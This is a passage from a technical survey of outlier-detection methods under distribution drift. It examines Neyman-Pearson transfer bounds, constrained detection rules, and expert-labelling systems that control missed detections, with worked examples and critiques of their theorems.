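If the user can label every normal subgroup and only their shares change, methods such as BCOPS can correct for the drift directly. In the hospital, this would mean defining and labelling every group of patients whose share might change. Chaudhari, Wald and Saria (2025), in *Open-Set Domain Adaptation Under Background Distribution Shift*, show that labels are not enough if the groups can also change internally. Even under a condition from earlier work, that each known class produces some inputs that no other class, known or new, produces, a learner's expected error can be at least 0.5. In their counterexample, the new sample consists of two kinds of input that were rare in the old data, one now normal and the other new. The rare-event assumption excludes this kind of drift.

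Knowing the density ratios between the old and drifted normal data would also solve the problem, but when the ratios are estimated from a contaminated sample, outliers are mistaken for drift. Wald and Saria's rule avoids estimating the ratios and needs only a bound on how much the probability of rare events can grow.

The closest assumption to theirs is separability, which means that the new category never occurs in the old data and every drifted normal input could have occurred there. With unlimited data, the learner could flag every input that never occurred in the old data. Wald and Saria treat separability as a special case with ε = 0 and conclude that the error shrinks at a rate that depends only on the class and the sample sizes. But separability makes the divergence zero only at α = 0, and a finite sample requires a positive α. Suppose one kind of input makes up 0.01% of the old data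 and all of the drifted normal data. A sample of 1,000 old inputs has a 90% chance of containing none of this kind, and the learner then cannot tell it from the new category. No single sample size is enough for every separable problem, so learning under separability is closer to what Garov and Chaudhuri call non-uniform learnability.

### Later versions of the rule

*Novel Node Category Detection Under Subpopulation Shift* (Chung, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2024) applied the rule to networks of linked items, such as papers that cite each other. Its method, RECO-SLIP, also trains the model to predict links, since linked items often belong to the same category. In one test of natural change over time, the old data were robotics-related papers from before 2007, and the new category was systems and control, which did not exist until that year. AUROC was 0.63 for the old-versus-new classifier,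 0.70 for the constrained rule alone and 0.71 with link prediction.

On four networks with artificial drift, RECO-SLIP's AUROC was 0.03 to 0.14 higher than the classifier's. The advantage shrank as the drift weakened. On two of these networks, no model flagged less than 1% of the old data, so Chung and colleagues raised the limit to 5%, which also allows more drift-related false alarms.

Chaudhari and colleagues extended the rule to large neural networks that also classify the known categories. Their method, CoLOR, trains one network with a separate output for each required share, rather than a new model for each one. On photographs of indoor scenes, with outdoor scenes as the new category, drift reduced the old-versus-new classifier's average precision from 1.00 to 0.54 and CoLOR's from 0.99 to 0.91. The new category made up about 7% of the new sample, and other methods matched CoLOR once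 the new category exceeded about 30%.

They also prove that, in a simplified model with more parameters than training examples, the old-versus-new classifier can have an AUROC below 0.5 while the constrained rule's exceeds 0.9. The theorem's conditions together imply that the new category makes up at most one in 65,536 new inputs. In the experiments, the competing methods failed when the new category made up less than 1%, and CoLOR's search began at 2%, so the theorem does not cover the cases they tested.

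## What do a few labelled examples from deployment buy?

When either drift or outliers could explain an unlabelled stream, expert labels can show which it is. If an engineer keeps the same score and needs only a new threshold, the binomial argument for calibration sets shows that 59 current normal inputs are enough to limit false alarms to 5% with 95% confidence, however far the normal data have drifted. Likewise, if the threshold is the lowest score among 59 current outliers, the detector misses at most 5% of such outliers, with the same confidence.

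Labelled outliers take far more work to collect than labelled normal inputs. If 1% of the stream are outliers, an expert who labels random inputs will find 59 normal ones after about 60 labels but will need about 5,900 labels to find 59 outliers. The limits on missed outliers and false alarms can also conflict. In the Gaussian example, the lowest of 59 outlier scores is typically about −0.27, and a detector with that threshold flags 61% of normal inputs.

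An engineer can get more from a few labels by combining them with plentiful data from an earlier setting, or by asking experts to label the most informative inputs as they arrive. Methods that use no deployment labels must assume more about the drift. For example, *Shift-adjusted Neyman-Pearson classifiers via single index modeling (SACSIM)* adapts a classifier to a new population using a small unlabelled sample, but relies on a partly specified statistical model.

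### When normal data and outliers both differ

In *Neyman-Pearson Classification under Both Null and Alternative Distributions Shift*, Kalan and colleagues combine a few labelled normal inputs and outliers from the target with many from the source. Their earlier algorithm, TLNP, required the normal data to have the same distribution in the source and target. Without that condition, the engineer does not know which false-alarm limit to impose on the source data. The table shows the source limit that corresponds to a 5% limit on the target in the Gaussian example, where source normal scores follow N(0,1).

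| Target normal scores | Threshold for 5% false alarms on the target | False-alarm rate of that threshold on the source |
|---|---|---|
| N(−0.5,1) | 1.145 | 12.6% |
| N(0,1) | 1.645 | 5.0% |
| N(0.5,1) | 2.145 | 1.6% |

A source limit of 5% is therefore needlessly strict in the first row and too loose in the last. A small target sample alone gives an imprecise estimate of the false-alarm rate. If a detector flags 4 of 40 normal target inputs, its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 24%.

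The method of Kalan and colleagues finds a source limit and then uses source outliers to reduce misses. Each comparison allows a margin for sampling error. The margins are t₀ for normal target inputs, t₁ for target outliers, s₀ for normal source inputs and s₁ for source outliers. Each margin shrinks like one over the square root of the sample size.

1. List the detectors whose false-alarm rate on the target sample is at most α + t₀ and whose miss rate there is within 6t₁ of a benchmark. The benchmark is the lowest miss rate of any detector with a sample false-alarm rate of at most α − t₀.
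2. Find the smallest source limit a, no lower than α, that at least one listed detector meets to within s₀. Discard the detectors that do not meet it.
3. Among the rest, find those within 2s₁ of the lowest miss rate on source outliers and those within 2t₁ of the lowest on target outliers. If any detector is in both groups, choose it. Otherwise, choose the one that misses the fewest target outliers.

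Step 2 uses the plentiful source data to remove detectors that met the target limit only by luck. How much this helps depends on the direction of drift. If target normal scores follow N(−0.5,1), the search returns a source limit of at most 12.6%. With unlimited source data, this limit keeps the target false-alarm rate at or below 5%, even if the target sample is small.

If the scores of normal examples follow N(0,1) on the source and N(0.5,1) on the target, keeping the target false-alarm rate at α = 5% requires a source limit of 1.6%, but the search never tries source limits below α. A detector that meets a 5% limit on the source can have a false-alarm rate of 12.6% on the target, and only more normal examples from the target can bring the guarantee closer to 5%. Source data therefore give less protection against drift that raises false alarms.

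### The theorem and its transfer moduli

Two functions, which Kalan and colleagues call transfer moduli, describe how well results on the source carry over to the target.

- φ₀(u) is the highest target Type I error of any detector whose source Type I error is at most u.
- φ₁(u) is the most by which a detector's target Type II error can exceed that of a reference detector h₀, if its source Type II error exceeds that of h₀ by at most u.

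The reference h₀ misses the fewest source outliers among the detectors that meet α on both source and target. Let Δ be the target Type II error of h₀ minus that of the best target detector. With probability at least 1 − 4δ, the chosen detector satisfies

target Type I error ≤ min{α + 2t₀, φ₀(a + 2s₀)},

excess target Type II error ≤ c × min{t₁, Δ + φ₁(4s₁)},

where c is a constant. In the Gaussian example with drift to N(0.5,1), φ₀(0.05) is 0.126. For more flexible detectors, φ₀ can be much larger. If a kind of input is very rare in the source but common among the target's normal data, a detector could flag all of it and still meet the source limit. The minimum then falls back on α + 2t₀, which depends only on target data.

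When a transfer exponent ρ exists, φ₁(u) grows no faster than a multiple of u^(1/ρ). If the normal data also have the same distribution in both settings, the theorem reduces to the earlier bounds for outlier shift.

The procedure similarly limits the excess Type II error when the source is misleading. The chosen detector always comes from the list in step 1, so it cannot do much worse on target outliers than the target sample alone would allow. If the two groups in step 3 do not overlap, every detector that does nearly best on the source has a miss rate on the target sample at least 2t₁ higher than the chosen detector's. That gap is too large to be sampling error, so the chosen detector has a lower true miss rate on the target than any of them, and therefore also satisfies the bound for detectors that do well on the source.

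An engineer cannot calculate φ₀, φ₁ or Δ without knowing the distributions, so the only false-alarm limit they can calculate from the theorem is α + 2t₀, which the target data alone would give.

### Why the theorem needs so many examples

Both errors in the theorem are averages of a surrogate loss, a smooth substitute for counting mistakes. The loss equals 1 at the decision boundary and never falls as a mistake gets worse, so it is at least 1 for every false alarm. A limit on the average loss therefore also limits the false-alarm rate. For Type II error, a near-minimal average loss does not guarantee a near-minimal miss rate, because a detector can reduce the loss by catching obvious outliers by a wider margin without catching more outliers.

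The margin for n normal target examples is

t₀ = K/√n, where K = 8BL + 2C√(2 ln(2/δ)).

B measures the complexity of the class of detectors, L is a limit on how steeply the loss rises, and C is a limit on its size. The theorem requires t₀ to be at most 7α/16. Suppose that α = 0.1, δ = 0.05 and C = 1, and ignore model complexity by setting B to zero. Then K = 2√(2 ln 40) ≈ 5.43, and the condition becomes

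n ≥ (5.43/0.04375)² ≈ 15,400.

The true requirement is higher because the theorem assumes a convex loss and a class containing a detector with a very low average loss on normal data. A convex loss that equals 1 at the boundary and is nearly 0 for a clearly normal score must be close to 2 or higher for the opposite score. Setting C to about 2 raises the requirement to about 61,000 examples. Even then, the confidence level is only 80%, and the limit α + 2t₀ is 18.75% at the smallest permitted sample size.

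Kalan and colleagues describe c as a universal constant, but part of their proof requires it to grow like 1/α. Suppose all outliers fall in a region that holds 10% of normal data, and a detector may flag a random share of that region. Lowering the false-alarm limit by one percentage point, from 10% to 9%, then reduces detection by ten points, from 100% to 90%.

### The heavy-rain experiments

Kalan and colleagues tested the method on two climate datasets, one with 124 measurements per example and the other with 6. The task was to detect heavy rain, and the source and target data came from different places. They used 40 normal examples and 40 outliers from the target, and between 50 and 950 of each from the source. The false-alarm limit was 10%. They tested on 1,700 target examples of each class and averaged the results over ten runs.

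On the first dataset, where the source was informative, the combined method kept the false-alarm rate just above the 10% limit. A detector trained only on the target exceeded the limit by more and missed more cases of heavy rain. On the second dataset, a detector trained only on the source missed a large share of heavy rain. The combined method avoided this and did about as well as the detector trained only on the target.

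These results are evidence for the method but do not test the theorem's bound. With 40 normal target examples, t₀ would be at least 0.86, so the limit α − t₀ in step 1 would be negative and no detector could meet it. The experiments must therefore have used smaller margins. The experiments also used a neural network with two hidden layers, whereas the theorem assumes a convex class of detectors. A second theorem shows that an algorithm can find a suitable detector in a reasonable number of steps, but it also requires a convex problem.

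An engineer who needs a firm limit on false alarms can again hold back a calibration set. A 10% limit with 95% confidence would require 29 of the 40 normal examples for calibration. That would leave only 11 for training, which makes the source data more valuable.

### Asking experts to label the stream

*Taming False Positives in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Human Feedback* (Vishwakarma, Lin and Vinayak, 2024) uses labels to control missed detections directly. Like many benchmarks, it treats normal data as the positive class, so the "false positives" in its title are missed outliers. Its system keeps the Type II error at or below a limit b, usually 5%, while flagging as few normal inputs as possible. This reverses the roles of the two errors in the Neyman-Pearson problem.

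In this setting, an expert already examines every flagged input, such as a brain scan that a diagnostic model cannot handle. The system starts by flagging everything. As labels accumulate, it raises the threshold and begins to accept inputs with low scores. It also sends each accepted input to the expert with a small probability p (0.2 in the experiments). Without these random checks, nobody would find the outliers that the detector misses.

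The system must then correct for having labelled only some of the accepted inputs. Suppose the expert finds 95 outliers among the flagged inputs and one among the random checks. Since one accepted input in five gets a label, that one outlier counts as five. The estimated miss rate is 5/(95 + 5), or 5%. The system can estimate the miss rate at any other threshold by dividing the weighted number of outliers below that threshold by the same total of 100.

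The 2024 version divides by the total number of outliers received, which is unknown because some accepted outliers are never labelled. A 2025 successor divides by the weighted total, as in this example.

### The confidence bound

An estimated miss rate of 5% would not be safe, because the true rate could be higher. The system therefore adds a margin and chooses the highest threshold at which the estimate plus the margin is at most b. For N outliers, the margin is

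√{(3c/N) × [2 ln ln(3cN/2) + ln(2L/δ)]}.

The term containing L, the number of candidate thresholds, makes the bound valid for all of them. The double logarithm makes it valid at every time, which is necessary because the system continually updates its threshold. The factor c equals 1 − r + r/p², where r is the share of outliers that come from random checks. With p = 0.2, each of these outliers contributes 25 to the average instead of 1, so infrequent checks make the estimate less precise.

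Whether an accepted input gets a label depends on the current threshold, which depends on earlier labels. The labels are therefore not independent, and an ordinary confidence interval would not be valid. Vishwakarma and colleagues show that the accumulated estimation error is a martingale, meaning that its expected next value equals its current value, so they use a bound for martingales instead. If the distributions do not change, with probability at least 1 − δ the miss rate stays at or below b at all times after an initial period.

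The theoretical margin is wide. With 1,000 candidate thresholds and δ = 0.2, it does not fall to 5% until the expert has found about 16,600 outliers. Until then, the system flags every input. The experiments instead use a heuristic margin of

0.5 × √{(c/N) × [ln ln(0.75cN) + ln(1/δ)]},

which reaches 5% after about 330 outliers. Vishwakarma and colleagues chose its constants by simulating coin tosses until the interval failed less than 5% of the time on average. That check does not establish validity at every threshold and every time, so the theorem does not cover the experiments.

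### How many labels the system uses

Vishwakarma and colleagues varied the share of outliers in the stream in simulations with bell-shaped scores and a 5% limit on the miss rate. The table gives averages over ten runs. The last two columns show when the miss rate came within a given distance of the limit, by which point the detector was no longer flagging many more normal inputs than necessary.

| Outliers in stream | Inputs before the first safe threshold | Outliers among them | Inputs until within 2.5 points of the limit | Inputs until within 1 point |
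|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 14,167 | 354 | 37,534 | 93,011 |
| 5% | 7,054 | 353 | 32,473 | 53,971 |
| 10% | 3,549 | 355 | 17,312 | 50,748 |
| 20% | 1,770 | 354 | 6,500 | 40,240 |

The system needed about 354 outliers before it could accept anything, whatever their share of the stream. If only one input in a thousand were an outlier, the expert would have to label about 354,000 inputs first.

The expert keeps labelling inputs after that. In the simulation, the average outlier score was 2.9 standard deviations above the average normal score. The best threshold that misses 5% of outliers flags 10.9% of normal inputs. When 20% of inputs are outliers, the detector flags about 28% of the stream and the random checks add another 14%, so the expert labels about 42% of all inputs even at the best threshold.

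A fixed threshold that flagged 5% of normal inputs would need no labels but would miss 10.9% of outliers in this simulation. Vishwakarma and colleagues cite much higher miss rates on real images, between 60% and 96%, for such thresholds in an earlier version of the OpenOOD benchmark. Their system kept misses below 5% with CIFAR-10 as the normal data, but a version without any margin exceeded that limit.

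### When the outliers or the normal data change

The guarantee assumes that future outliers follow the same distribution as past ones. In one simulation, the outlier scores moved a quarter of a standard deviation closer to the scores of normal inputs after 50,000 inputs. With the threshold that was best for the old outliers, the miss rate would rise from 5% to 8.2%. By then the system had seen about 10,000 old outliers, so their labels would dominate the estimate for a long time.

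Vishwakarma and colleagues therefore estimate the miss rate from only the most recent outliers. If the estimate minus the margin exceeds b, the system registers a change in the outliers. It can then discard its labels and flag everything until it has enough new ones. Flagging everything stops further misses at once, but the detector breaks its limit from the change until the system detects it, and the theorem gives no bound on how long that takes.

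A shorter window detects changes sooner but requires a wider margin. With 5,000 outliers, the heuristic margin is at least 1.4 percentage points, so the detector's target miss rate has to be about 3.6%. In the original simulation, the detector then flags 14% of normal inputs instead of 10.9%. In the experiments, a window of 10,000 outliers gave a better balance than one of 5,000.

Drift in the normal data changes the false-alarm rate, which the system never limits, but it does not affect the miss rate, because the system sets its threshold using only outliers. Vishwakarma and colleagues simulated normal scores that moved an eighth of a standard deviation towards the outliers. At the best threshold, the false-alarm rate rose from 16% to 20%, while the miss rate stayed at 5%. The effect is larger when the normal and outlier scores overlap more. In the main Gaussian example, drift in the normal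 data to N(0.5,1) raises the false-alarm rate from 36% to 56% for a detector that misses 5% of outliers.

### Learning a better score from the same labels

With a fixed score, the system can reduce the number of normal inputs it flags only so far. *Adaptive Scoring and Thresholding with Human Feedback for Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yamada, Vishwakarma and Vinayak, 2025) also uses the labelled outliers to improve the score. Its method, ASAT, trains a small network on the features of an existing image classifier to accept stored normal images and flag the outliers that the expert has found. ASAT then discards the threshold from training and sets a safe one using a confidence bound. It retrains the network after every 100 new outliers at first, and less often later.

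Yamada and colleagues widen the margin to allow for the number of scores the system has used. This correction would be enough if each score were fixed before the labels arrived, but ASAT trains each new score on the same outliers that it then uses to estimate that score's miss rate. A network that memorised those outliers would appear to miss none of them, even if it missed many new ones. The proof does not account for this, so the guarantee has a gap. Setting the threshold only with outliers not used in training would close the gap, but would require more labels.

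In experiments with CIFAR-10 images as the normal data, ASAT kept misses below 5% when the outliers did not change. The outliers came from CIFAR-100 alone or mixed with two other photograph collections. ASAT began more slowly than the system with a fixed score because its margin was wider. When both started from a score called energy, ASAT had improved the share of normal images accepted by more than 40% by the end. An ordinary classifier trained on the same kind of data exceeded the 5% limit because its training did not enforce one.

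A system that specialises in past outliers can do worse than a fixed score when the outliers change. After a switch from CIFAR-100 images to photographs of places, or the reverse, ASAT at first exceeded the limit by more than the fixed score did, though it recovered quickly. Neither system exceeded the limit when the new outliers were easier to distinguish from normal images than the old ones.

Both systems also assume the expert's labels are correct. Suppose the expert recognises every flagged outlier but mistakes half the accepted ones for normal inputs. An estimated miss rate of 5% then corresponds to a true rate of about 9.5%. Such mistakes are plausible, since the outliers a detector accepts are often those that look most normal.

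### Which error should the labels control?

The two approaches need different labels and give different guarantees.

| | Combining source and target data | Continuous expert labelling |
|---|---|---|
| Labels from deployment | One batch of normal inputs and outliers | All flagged inputs and a random share of accepted ones |
| Type I error | At most α plus slack | No limit |
| Type II error | Surrogate loss close to the lowest possible at α | At most b |
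| If normal data drift later | The Type I limit may fail | The Type II limit holds, but false alarms may rise |
| If outliers change later | The Type I limit holds, but misses may rise | The Type II limit may fail until the system adapts |

Limiting misses makes sense when an expert can review many inputs and a missed outlier is dangerous. It may be impractical when outliers are very rare, because the expert would have to label a huge number of normal inputs to find enough outliers.

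Continuous labelling also lets an operator track the false-alarm rate, although Vishwakarma and colleagues do not use it to limit that rate. Each flagged normal input counts once, and each normal input from the random checks counts 1/p times. If p is 0.2 and the expert finds 40 normal inputs among those flagged and 152 among the random checks, the estimated false-alarm rate is 40/(40 + 760), or 5%. With estimates of both error rates, the operator can see when no threshold meets both limits. The system then needs a better score or the option to leave some inputs undecided.
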